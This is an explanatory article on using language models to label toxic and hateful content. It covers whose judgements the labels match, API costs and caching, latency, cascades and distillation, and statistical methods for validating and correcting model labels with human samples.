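### Whose judgement do the labels match?

When people disagree about comments, a model's labels might systematically match those of one group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual annotators whose gender, education and, in most cases, race were known. It used two datasets on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness.

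The differences were small, at most about five percentage points, and had no common direction. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. The best predictor of whether a model would agree with an annotator was how much the annotators disagreed with each other about the text. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) similarly found, from about 220,000 annotations in five datasets, that race affected agreement inconsistently and that the difficulty of the text and the sensitivity of the annotator explained more.

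*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) seems to contradict this. It used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive people in three age groups find a set of texts. The model's estimated range should have contained a group's true figure at least 90% of the time, but did so only 11.7% of the time. People aged 50 or over were the hardest group to match. Telling the model to answer as a member of the group raised the 11.7% only to 13.3%.

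Both kinds of result can be true, because a model that rates everything as more offensive than people do will be wrong for every age group even if it favours none. Brown and colleagues measured whether the models favoured a group, while the work on GPT-5.2 measured how far its estimates were from each group's actual views. A researcher who wants to report what older people find offensive needs accurate estimates, and would have to correct the model's estimates with labels from older people.

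Telling a model to label text as a particular kind of person can change its labels. Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, told four models that they were annotators of a given gender, race, religion or disability status. GPT-4o labelled about 3,000 tweets as a Muslim and as a non-Muslim annotator, and its labels differed for 8.5% of them. The experiment did not compare these labels with those of real Muslims and non-Muslims, so it is unclear whether the changes reflect their views.

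Matching the majority of annotators is not always desirable. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate language hostile to Black people as less toxic and posts in African-American English as more toxic. If such annotators form the majority for a dataset, a model that shares their bias will score better against the gold labels than one that avoids it.

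## What does a label cost in money and time?

In HateDecide, the October 2026 comparison of hate-speech classifiers, labeling 1,000 short texts with each of three commercial models cost between 3 cents and $1.18. The most expensive model took about 1.4 seconds per text, which is too slow for live chat but fast enough for research. A trained classifier is cheaper only at high volume, and the volume needed rises each time vendors cut their prices. If people review every post a model flags, their time can easily cost more than the model, so a more expensive model with fewer false alarms may save money.

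### How vendors calculate the price

Vendors charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. But a label is only a few tokens long, so most of the bill usually comes from the instructions, which the model processes again for every post.

The charges recorded by Paschalides and colleagues show this. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI, and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. Suppose both models read x tokens and wrote y tokens per text, with no discounts. In millionths of a dollar per text, the charges were then

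2x + 10y = 1,177 for Sol

0.20x + 1.20y = 120 for Luna

The solution is about 530 input tokens and 12 output tokens. HateCheck's sentences are short, so nearly all of the input must have been instructions. The input accounts for 90% of Sol's cost.

The table applies these token counts to OpenAI's current models. The prices, in dollars per million tokens, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an OpenAI rate card for business customers.

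| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | $4.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | $1.18 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5.00 | $0.59 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | $0.06 |

HateDecide did not include any of these four versions, so a platform would have to test their accuracy before choosing one by price.

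### Long policies, examples and reasoning

A real moderation policy may be much longer than 530 tokens. Suppose a platform's policy is 2,000 tokens long, its average post is 60 tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol returns a 12-token label.

| Request | Cost per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|
| Policy and post | $4.24 |
| The same, with 16 labelled examples of 80 tokens each | $6.80 |
| Policy and post, with 300 tokens of reasoning before the label | $7.24 |
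| Policy and post, at the half-price batch rate | $2.12 |
| Policy and post, with the policy cached | $0.44 |

Reasoning is expensive because the model generates it as text, which the vendor bills as output. OpenAI's price per token doesn't depend on how much a model reasons, but more reasoning usually means more tokens.

Batch processing suits work that can wait, and OpenAI charges half the standard rate for it, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. For several of its newer models, OpenAI takes 30% off background requests with a completion window of two hours and 40% off those with a window of eight hours. Faster processing costs more. Fast mode costs twice the standard rate, and Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 Sol costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Keeping the data in a particular region adds 10%.

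### Caching, and why a longer prompt can be cheaper

Caching lowers the price when many requests begin with the same text. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text for at least 30 minutes. When later requests reuse the stored text, it charges 5% of the normal price for that text with GPT-6.2 Sol and 10% with most other recent models.

The discount applies only when the opening of each request matches exactly, so the policy must come before the post. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's software moves anything in the request's "instructions" field to the end of the prompt and bills it at full price every time, so a developer who wants the discount has to put the policy in the first message. Examples chosen to resemble each post also miss the discount, because they change from one request to the next. Choosing them can still be cheaper than sending a large fixed set. Kath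 and colleagues cite a 2024 study of financial texts in which a program retrieved only 2.2% of the available examples and accuracy was at least as good as GPT-4's with ordinary few-shot prompting.

OpenAI's recent models can cache an opening only if it has at least 1,024 tokens. The minimum for Claude Haiku 5.5 on Amazon's cloud service is 512, according to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*. A prompt of 530 tokens is therefore too short for OpenAI's discount, and lengthening it can make it cheaper. OpenAI gives a formula for the point at which this happens. Suppose the shared instructions are L tokens long and the platform sends N requests. Without caching, the instructions cost as much as N × L ordinary input tokens. If someone extends them to the minimum length, M, the first request pays the storage rate, w, and the others pay the reduced rate, r. The two costs are equal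 when

N × L = M × (w + (N − 1) × r), so L = M × (r + (w − r) / N)

For GPT-6.2 Sol, M is 1,024, w is 1.25 and r is 0.05. With 1,000 requests, L is about 52 tokens, so extending the shared instructions saves money if they are longer than that. If 500 of the 530 tokens in HateDecide's prompts were shared instructions, extending them to 1,024 tokens would reduce the cost of 1,000 labels from $1.18 to about $0.28.

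OpenAI recommends filling the extra space with useful instructions or examples and testing the prompt again. The savings above are a best case, because stored text sits on individual machines and in busy periods some requests may go to a machine that doesn't have it.

### Measured prices and speeds

Paschalides and colleagues recorded the price and speed of each model on the 3,728 HateCheck sentences. They waited for each label before sending the next sentence. The local models ran on an Nvidia T4, a modest GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), and the researchers did not estimate what that hardware cost.

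| Model | Cost per 1,000 texts | Median time | Slowest 5% took at least | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $1.177 | 1,426 ms | 2,124 ms | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.120 | 844 ms | 1,273 ms | 0.974 |
| Jev | $0.033 | 336 ms | 537 ms | 0.960 |
| CoPE, local | not estimated | 266 ms | 277 ms | 0.936 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B, local | not estimated | 184 ms | 325 ms | 0.782 |
| Laya, local | not estimated | 48 ms | 93 ms | 0.701 |

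Sol costs almost ten times as much as Luna and 36 times as much as Jev, and on HateCheck it scored 0.2 points higher than Luna and 1.6 points higher than Jev. But HateCheck's sentences are unusually clear, and Sol's lead was larger on Dynamic, at seven points over Jev and four over Luna. On MHS, Sol scored slightly below both.

These prices are lower than older estimates. In 2025, Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote that leading models often cost cents per request, which made them unaffordable for platforms that make billions of decisions a day. Sol cost about an eighth of a cent. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a general language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a specialised decision model. Sol cost close to 40 times as much as Jev, but Luna cost less than four times as much.

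Splitting a definition into several questions also raised Jev's cost, by 64% on HateCheck (two questions) and by 139% on Dynamic (three questions). Sol and Luna cost only about 7% more on HateCheck, because they answered all the questions in one reply. Splitting hardly changed the speed of these three models, but it nearly doubled SemIf's time per text.

### A million posts a day

At HateDecide's prices, labelling a million short posts a day would cost about $1,177 with Sol, $120 with Luna or $33 with Jev. The yearly cost would be about $430,000, $44,000 or $12,000, respectively.

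A platform cannot send the posts one at a time, because Sol would get through only about 57,000 a day. A million posts a day is an average of 11.6 per second. The number of requests in progress at any moment is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes:

11.6 per second × 1.43 seconds ≈ 17 requests

Luna would need about 10 parallel requests and Jev about 4. Laya handled 18.7 texts per second, or 1.6 million a day, so a single T4 could keep up with average traffic. But if posts arrive at three times the average rate in the busiest hour, Sol would need about 50 parallel requests.

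Vendors also limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. At 542 tokens per post, the load averages about 380,000 tokens per minute and reaches 1.1 million in that busiest hour. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists limits of 1 million, 4 million and 40 million for its three paid levels, so the platform would need at least the second level.

### Which uses can wait a second?

Speed hardly matters to a researcher labelling an existing collection. Labelling 1.25 million comments, as many as in Yue and Vance's study of news sites, would cost about $1,470 at Sol's HateDecide price, or half that in a batch. The actual bill would be somewhat higher, because news comments are longer than HateCheck's sentences. A developer grading a chatbot's past answers can also wait. So can a moderator handling an appeal, because reading the case will take far longer than a second.

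It is harder to label posts while users wait to publish them. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model that takes longer than 100 milliseconds cannot filter content in real time, so a platform must either keep users waiting or check posts after publication, when harmful ones may already be circulating. Their own model may be too slow by this standard, since they report that it takes under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a much more powerful GPU than the T4. Only Laya had a median time below 100 milliseconds in the table above.

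The limit seems right for live chat, where several messages may arrive each second, but too strict for forums and news comments. A site could show a comment to its author immediately and to everyone else two seconds later, and few people would notice. The wait would be longer with reasoning turned on.

### When does a trained classifier pay?

A trained classifier has high fixed costs but costs very little per text. The platform has to pay for labelled examples, training and a server, and has to pay for new labels and training whenever its policy changes substantially. A prompted model has almost no fixed costs but charges for every text. The yearly volume at which the two cost the same is

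V = (R × F + H) / p

where F is the cost of labelling and training, R is the number of times a year the platform does this, H is the yearly cost of the server, and p is the prompted model's price per text.

Suppose three people label each of 5,000 posts at 20 cents per judgement, which comes to $3,000. A developer's time for training and testing costs another $5,000, and a server with a GPU costs $300 a month. These amounts are assumptions, and a platform should replace them with its own. With one round of training a year, the classifier's annual cost is $8,000 + $3,600 = $11,600. The table shows how many posts a day a platform needs before the classifier is cheaper than a prompted model.

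| Compared with | Trained once a year | Trained four times a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, $1.177 per 1,000 | 27,000 | 83,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.120 per 1,000 | 265,000 | 813,000 |
| Jev, $0.033 per 1,000 | 963,000 | 3.0 million |

A small forum would therefore save nothing by training its own model, while a large social network would almost certainly save money. A platform in between has to guess how prices will change. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*. Before the cut, the trained classifier would have become cheaper than Luna at 53,000 posts a day, a fifth of the current threshold.

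Accuracy can matter more than the break-even point. A platform might pay to train a model even at low volume if the gain were as large as on MHS, where DistilBERT beat Sol by at least 11 points. Such gains often don't carry over to other texts, so the money could be wasted if the posts on the platform change.

OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so a new customer who wants a fine-tuned model has to train an open model or go to another company. OpenAI lists its moderation endpoint as free, but the endpoint's categories are fixed.

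### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap model labels every text and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive model. Doubtful usually means that the cheap model's score is close to the threshold. If the cheap model costs c₁ per text, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share q of texts goes to the second model, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂

Labeling every text with Jev and sending 10% of them on to Sol would cost about $0.15 per 1,000 texts ($0.033 + 0.10 × $1.177), about an eighth of the price of Sol alone. Most users would wait a third of a second, but those whose posts go to Sol would wait about 1.8 seconds.

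Luna would label all of the texts for $0.12 per 1,000, which makes the saving less impressive. Luna is also more accurate than Jev on HateCheck and Dynamic. This cascade is worth its price only if Sol corrects many errors on doubtful texts that both Jev and Luna would make.

There are few published measurements of cascades for hate speech. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues kept Laya's label for 80% of texts and used Sol's for the 20% where Laya's label was least certain. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

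| Dataset | Laya alone | Laya with 20% sent to Sol | Sol alone | Luna alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.658 | 0.729 | 0.897 | 0.858 |
| MHS | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.682 | 0.691 |
| HateXplain | 0.730 | 0.763 | 0.776 | 0.677 |

The cascade from Laya to Sol scored higher than Laya alone every time. On MHS it also beat Sol, which can happen when two models make different errors and the cheaper one is usually right when its confidence is high. On Dynamic it closed less than a third of the gap between Laya and Sol, because Laya made many of its errors with fairly high confidence, and those texts were never sent to Sol. The choice of second model also matters, since sending the same 20% of HateXplain posts to Luna lowered macro-F1 to 0.714, below Laya's own score.

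Sol's share of the work would cost about $0.24 per 1,000 texts at the HateCheck price, twice the cost of using Luna for every text. Luna alone would therefore be cheaper than the cascade on Dynamic, and it is also 13 points more accurate there. On HateXplain, the cascade is 9 points more accurate than Luna. The researchers combined labels they had already collected and did not time the cascade as a whole.

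A platform where hate speech is rare might instead send the second model only the posts that the cheap model scores highest. The second model could remove many of the false alarms, but it would miss hateful posts that the first had scored low. In the large Twitter sample described earlier, the 3.2% of tweets that trained detectors scored highest contained about half of the hateful ones. Sending these to Sol would cost 4 cents per 1,000 tweets in the whole stream, but the cascade could find at most about half of the hate speech.

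### Training a small model on a large model's labels

In distillation, a large model labels the training texts and a small model learns from those labels. The platform then pays for the large model only to label the training texts.

Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 project in which Horych and others used three language models to label 48,330 texts for media bias and took the majority vote. Classifiers trained only on these labels performed about as well as, or better than, classifiers trained on expert labels from BABE and a similar dataset. They also outscored the models that supplied the labels by 5–9% on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. A small classifier can outscore those models because the majority vote removes some of their individual errors, and training on many texts averages out more of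 them.

Labeling each text three times would produce about 145,000 labels and cost about $170 at Sol's HateDecide price, or $85 in a batch. In the break-even example above, human labels for 5,000 posts cost $3,000. If the platform used model labels instead, the yearly cost of the trained classifier would fall from $11,600 to about $8,800, and the classifier would be cheaper than Luna at about 200,000 or more posts a day.

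Averaging does not remove errors that the large models share. If they tend to flag harmless comments containing "you", the small model will probably learn to do the same. Kath and colleagues note that the models in the media-bias project had distinct political leanings, which showed in their labels.

A language model can also write the training texts. For the 2022 dataset ToxiGen, researchers used GPT-3 to produce 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about different groups. Training on them made classifiers considerably better at recognising implied toxicity, but people still had to check the texts and correct some of the labels. More generated text is not always worth paying for, since the study of financial texts found that each additional batch of examples helped less.

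### The cost of human review

Human review costs far more per post than Sol or Luna. Suppose a reviewer costs $15 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each post. Each decision then costs 12.5 cents, or $125 per 1,000, which is about 100 times Sol's price and 1,000 times Luna's. Reviewing a million posts a day would cost $125,000 and take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Doubling the reviewers' speed would halve these figures, but people would still cost about 50 times as much as Sol.

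Human review costs money and also requires reviewers to read or watch disturbing material all day. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that models will reduce this exposure, but they also cite research in which automation shifted human work to monitoring the system, hearing appeals and explaining decisions.

Human review is expensive, so the number of posts a model sends to reviewers can matter more than the model's own price. On a platform with a million posts a day, nearly all of them harmless, each extra percentage point in the false-positive rate sends reviewers about 10,000 more posts a day. Under the assumptions above, reviewing them costs $1,250 a day, more than Sol's entire bill.

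Luna would save the platform $1,057 a day compared with Sol. If people review every flagged post, that saving disappears once Luna's false-positive rate is about 0.85 percentage points higher than Sol's. The difference was about 24 points on HateXplain. It would be smaller in ordinary traffic, where fewer posts are offensive, but it could easily be more than one point. A platform that acts on the labels without human review avoids the cost of reviewers, but the errors affect its users.

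## How can the labels be checked and corrected?

To check a model's labels, people need to label a random sample of the same texts. An analyst can use the human labels to estimate error rates, choose a threshold and correct a measured rate or trend. About a thousand labels can be enough to detect a large false trend, but measuring recall precisely can take tens of thousands when hate speech is rare. High overall agreement between the model and people can hide errors that all fall on one kind of text.

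### Drawing and labelling the sample

The analyst draws a random sample of texts from the collection being labelled, because error rates on a public test set may not apply to it. People then label the sample using the same written policy the model was given, without seeing the model's answers.

The number of people who label each text and the context they see can change the result. Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a news comment is to be toxic if it replies to a toxic comment. The ratio was 2.39 when they used all of a comment's raters and 1.63 when they used one rater per comment, because individual raters' errors make the pattern look weaker. In a smaller set of replies, the ratio was 2.48 for raters who saw only the reply and 3.36 for raters who also saw the comment being answered.

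The next step is to calculate precision and recall with their uncertainty. For a share p measured on n texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For precision, n is the number of flagged texts in the sample. For recall, n is the number of toxic texts in the sample, which may be small. About 7.6% of the news comments are toxic, so a random sample of 500 contains about 38 toxic comments. If the model flags 30 of them, its recall is 79%, plus or minus 13 percentage points.

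The table shows how many texts people would have to label to measure a recall of about 80%. They would need about 62 toxic texts for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and about 246 for a margin of 5 points.

| Share of texts that are toxic or hateful | Labels for ±10 points | Labels for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% (the news comments) | 820 | 3,240 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 24,600 |
| 0.29% (hateful tweets in the large Twitter sample) | 21,400 | 84,800 |

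Precision takes less labeling to measure than recall, because people only need to label a sample of the flagged texts. Suppose a model flags 5,000 of 100,000 posts, and people find that 160 of a sample of 400 flagged posts are toxic. Precision is 40%, give or take 5 points, so about 2,000 of the flagged posts are toxic. To estimate recall, people also label 1,000 unflagged posts and find 5 toxic ones. At that rate, the model missed about 475 toxic posts among the 95,000 it didn't flag, and recall is 2,000/2,475 = 81%. But because the estimate rests on only 5 posts, the true number of misses could be from about 150 to 1,100, and recall from 64% to 93%.

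If the model gives scores, labelling more of the posts just below the threshold should narrow this range, because most misses are probably there. The analyst then needs to give each post a known chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance, so that a post with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten.

### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

A platform has to decide how much worse it is to miss a toxic comment than to flag a harmless one. In this made-up example, people labelled 1,000 comments and found 76 toxic. The last three columns show the weighted total of the errors, counting each false alarm as 1.

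| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 4 | A miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 120 | 136 | 184 | 280 |
| Middle | 31 | 40 | 71 | 164 | 350 |
| High | 51 | 10 | 61 | 214 | 520 |

The high threshold is best if a false positive and a miss are equally bad, the middle one if a miss is four times as bad, and the low one if a miss is ten times as bad. The analyst should then measure the chosen threshold's error rates on a separate set of labels, because a threshold usually performs better on the sample used to choose it than on new text.

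### Are the scores real probabilities?

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are toxic. With a calibrated score, the best threshold follows directly from the costs:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5 = 0.2. This calculation works only when the scores are real probabilities. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores to a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance in that collection, it would mean only about 16% on a site where 7.6% of comments are toxic. Multiplying the odds of 7 to 3 by the site's odds of 7.6 to 92.4 gives odds of about 0.19 to 1, or 16%.

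Mazzoni and Failla checked the calibration of Jev and Laya. They sorted texts into ten groups by score and compared the average score in each group with the share of its texts that annotators called offensive. On the OLID tweets, the average gap was 14.9 percentage points for Jev and 7.8 for Laya. On HateXplain's offensive and normal posts, it was 33.2 points for Jev and 23.0 for Laya. Jev scored 81% of these posts above 0.5, although about 42% were offensive.

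Adding five similar labelled posts to the input reduced Jev's calibration gaps to 9.7 and 20.2 points but increased Laya's to 34.6 and 49.5 points. Calibration therefore needs to be checked again whenever the input format changes.

### Which texts should people review?

Confidence values can help choose texts for human review even if they are badly calibrated, as long as they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Jev and Laya return a confidence value with each choice. The table shows the results when a platform accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.8. In every test, the input included similar past decisions. For the Reddit comments, the model also had to name the broken rule, if any.

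| Texts | Model | Accuracy, all labels | Share accepted | Accuracy, accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| OLID tweets | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain posts | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Reddit comments | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Bluesky posts | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| Reddit comments | Laya | 36.7% | 2.0% | 49.6% |

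Jev's confidence is most useful on the Bluesky posts. If people reviewed only the 28% of posts where its confidence is low, they would see about 69% of its errors. On HateXplain, a quarter of the labels accepted without review would still be wrong. Laya's confidence doesn't help on Bluesky, because its confident labels are slightly less accurate than its labels overall.

These figures combine false alarms and misses. A platform should check each type of error separately among the accepted labels, because a model could be very accurate on harmless posts and still miss much of the abuse. It should also send a small random share of confident labels to reviewers, who would otherwise never see the model's confident mistakes.

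### Why high agreement is not enough

If a model labels the 1.25 million news comments, flags as many as the human raters did, and agrees with them at a kappa of 0.9, it disagrees with them on only about 1.4% of comments, half of them misses and half false alarms. Yue and Vance prove that the trend in such a model's labels can still fall anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 percentage points of toxicity per level of replies, compared with −0.12 in the human labels.

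The proof works because kappa depends only on the number of errors, while a trend also depends on where they occur. The measured trend is highest when the false alarms are all on the deepest harmless comments and the misses are all on the shallowest toxic ones, and lowest when this is reversed. At a kappa of 0.5, it can range from −3.02 to +7.12.

Real errors are rarely so extreme, but choosing the model or prompt with the highest agreement is still risky. In every collection Yue and Vance tested, the labeller with the highest kappa clearly distorted at least one pattern. Of the four prompts they compared for Claude Haiku 5.5, the one with the highest agreement added 0.29 points per level to the model's false rise.

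A better check compares human and model labels separately within each group that matters to the study. People should label enough comments at each depth if the study measures a trend with depth, or enough from each forum if it compares forums.

The analyst can also calculate the trend using only comments that people labeled non-toxic. Every flag in this set is a false alarm, so any clear trend comes from the model's errors. Yue and Vance found a rise of 1.02 points per level for Haiku, which often mistakes "you" for hostility, and one of 0.01 for a single human rater.

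### Correcting a measured rate

If an analyst knows a model's error rates, a standard formula turns the share of texts it flags into an estimate of the share that are toxic. Let m be the flagged share, t the true share, TPR the true-positive rate (recall) and FPR the false-positive rate. The flagged texts are the toxic ones that the model catches plus the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

m = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)

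Solving for t gives

t = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In a 5% sample of the news comments, Haiku flagged 22.3% of comments overall, 65.0% of the toxic ones and 18.8% of the others. The corrected rate is (22.3 − 18.8) / (65.0 − 18.8) = 7.6%. Apart from rounding, this must match the human figure of 7.5%, because the error rates come from the same comments.

The error rates are estimates, and small mistakes in them can change the corrected rate a lot. If the analyst estimated the false-positive rate at 17.8% instead of 18.8%, the corrected rate would be 9.5%. With error rates estimated from 1,000 human labels, the margin of error for Haiku's corrected rate is about 5 points. Using the same labels to estimate the toxic share directly would give a margin of about 1.6 points. The formula is therefore mainly useful when the analyst has error rates from earlier texts but no human labels for the new ones,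 and it works only if those rates still apply.

The correction also fails when error rates differ between the groups being compared and the analyst uses an average. In the earlier example of two forums, 10% of comments are toxic on each, but the model flags 12.5% on the first and 21.5% on the second. An analyst who used the correct recall of 80% and the average false-positive rate of 10% for both would get corrected rates of 3.6% and 16.4%, which widens the false gap from 9 points to about 13. With each forum's own false-positive rate, the formula gives the correct rate of 10% for both.

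The same happens with trends. To correct a trend, analysts divide it by TPR − FPR. For Haiku this is about 0.46, so the correction turns a false rise of 0.93 points per level into one of 2.02. Yue and Vance tested the correction on 441 combinations of labeller, collection and pattern, and it moved the result further from the human one in 56% of them.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

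More reliable methods use human labels to correct the final estimate directly. The simplest is prediction-powered inference. In a later version called PPI++, the estimate of a rate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in the whole collection − model's rate in the sample)

The weight λ determines how much the model's labels affect the estimate. Suppose people call 8.0% of a random sample of 1,000 comments toxic. Haiku flags 23.5% of the sample but only 22.3% of the whole collection, so the sample probably contains a slightly higher share of toxic comments than the collection does. With λ = 1, the estimate for the collection is 8.0 + (22.3 − 23.5) = 6.8%.

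The estimate can be unbiased even if the model is badly biased. The model's average has the same expected value in a random sample as in the whole collection, so its bias cancels out (*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, 2026).

How much the model helps depends on how strongly its labels correlate with the human ones. With Haiku's error rates on news comments, the best λ is only about 0.19. At that value, the confidence interval is about 4% narrower than with human labels alone, whereas at λ = 1 it would be 60% wider. A model whose labels had a correlation of 0.8 with the human ones would narrow it by 40%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using the model's probabilities for every label, instead of only its top label, can also affect the result's precision.

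Design-based supervised learning (DSL) applies a similar correction in regressions, for example to test whether toxicity rises with depth. Each text gets a predicted label, and the texts that people have labelled get a corrected one:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

If the prediction is 0.3, a person labels the text toxic (1), and the text had a 10% chance of being selected for human labeling, the corrected label is 0.3 + (1 − 0.3)/0.1 = 7.3. This makes no sense as a label for one text, but the correction is scaled up to account for similar texts that nobody checked, and the errors cancel out on average. The analyst must know every text's chance of selection, and none can be zero.

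Human labels are most useful where the model is least certain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to choose which texts people label. Its intervals remain valid even if the analyst checks the result repeatedly and stops once it is precise enough. In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. For studies of differences between groups of people, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* proposes collecting more labels from the groups whose views the model predicts poorly.

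### Threadsafe

Yue and Vance designed a method called Threadsafe to estimate patterns in conversations. People first label a pilot sample, which is a tenth of the comments they will label in total. A statistical model then predicts the human label of every comment from the language model's output, the scores of other classifiers and the comment's place in the thread. People label the rest of their share in four rounds, and comments are more likely to be selected if their labels are uncertain and would strongly affect the result. The final estimate combines the predictions with corrections weighted as in DSL.

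Yue and Vance proved that the estimated trend is unbiased however bad the language model's labels are. They then simulated 500 audits for each of many combinations of labeller, collection and number of human labels. The middle columns show how often the 95% interval contained the true value with 250 human labels, which should be in 95% of audits. The last column compares interval widths with 1,000 to 8,000 labels, and a figure below 1 means Threadsafe's interval is narrower.

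| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Threadsafe's width ÷ this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | 1 |
| Active inference (more labels where the model is unsure) | 94.4% | 85% | 0.81 |
| DSL | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Random sample of human labels only | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |
| Calibrated model scores | 21.4% | 0% | not compared |

PPI++ and DSL have low coverage mainly for patterns that depend on a few comments in small threads, because a small random sample may miss those comments. Calibrated scores do much worse because calibrating on all comments together does not remove the pattern in the errors. With more human labels, their confidence intervals become narrower but remain centered on the wrong value.

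With 1,000 human labels, Threadsafe's margin of error for the depth trend was about 0.54 points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. At 20 cents per judgement and three people per comment, these labels would cost $600. Even with 8,000 labels, the margin was 0.16, too large to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend. Like the other methods, Threadsafe estimates what human raters would say, so it cannot correct a bias that the raters share.

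### Can the choice of model reverse a conclusion?

*Large Language Model Hacking* measures how often model labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. It repeats 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including hate speech detection, with 18 models and several prompts. It then uses the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

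Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of the cases where human labels showed none, and at least one reversed the direction of the difference in 68.3% of the cases where human labels did show one.

Honest researchers can also draw wrong conclusions from a model's labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. They failed to show 32% of the differences that human labels showed, and reversed another 4%. Some of these disagreements are less serious than they sound, because two almost identical results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. Errors were most common near that threshold, but they also occurred for strong effects.

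The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can cause the same problem. Yue and Vance drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 news comments and tested whether toxicity rose or fell significantly with depth. Haiku's labels gave a different answer from the human labels in 70% to 100% of samples, usually a rise where the human labels showed no clear trend.

*Large Language Model Hacking* reports worse results than Yue and Vance for methods that combine human and model labels. DSL and a similar method reduced false discoveries, but they raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a language model. Yue and Vance's version of DSL also used other classifiers and the structure of the threads, which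 may explain why it did better. An analyst with 1,000 human labels should therefore report the estimate from those labels alone as well as the combined one.

### What a study should record

Many researchers skip these checks. Of 85 papers that recommend language models for labelling, *Large Language Model Hacking* found that 48 ignored validation. A reader can judge or repeat a study only if it reports the following:

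- **Snapshot:** the exact version of the model and, as Evertz and colleagues recommend, an open model's level of quantisation.
- **Prompt:** the full text, including definitions and examples, along with every other prompt and model the researchers tried and how they chose between them. Deciding on these before the analysis makes it harder to pick a convenient result.
- **Settings:** the temperature, reasoning level, answer format, threshold and treatment of unusable replies, and any limit on text length. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, Hartmann and colleagues note, but its documentation did not say so.
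- **Date:** when the model labelled the texts.
- **Human sample:** how the researchers selected the texts, each text's chance of selection, the instructions, the number of raters per text, the context they saw and how often they disagreed.

Researchers should also publish the human and model labels, because nobody can recreate the model's labels once the vendor retires the snapshot. If they can't share the posts, they can release the labels with record identifiers, as Hartmann and colleagues did with their archive of Perspective scores.
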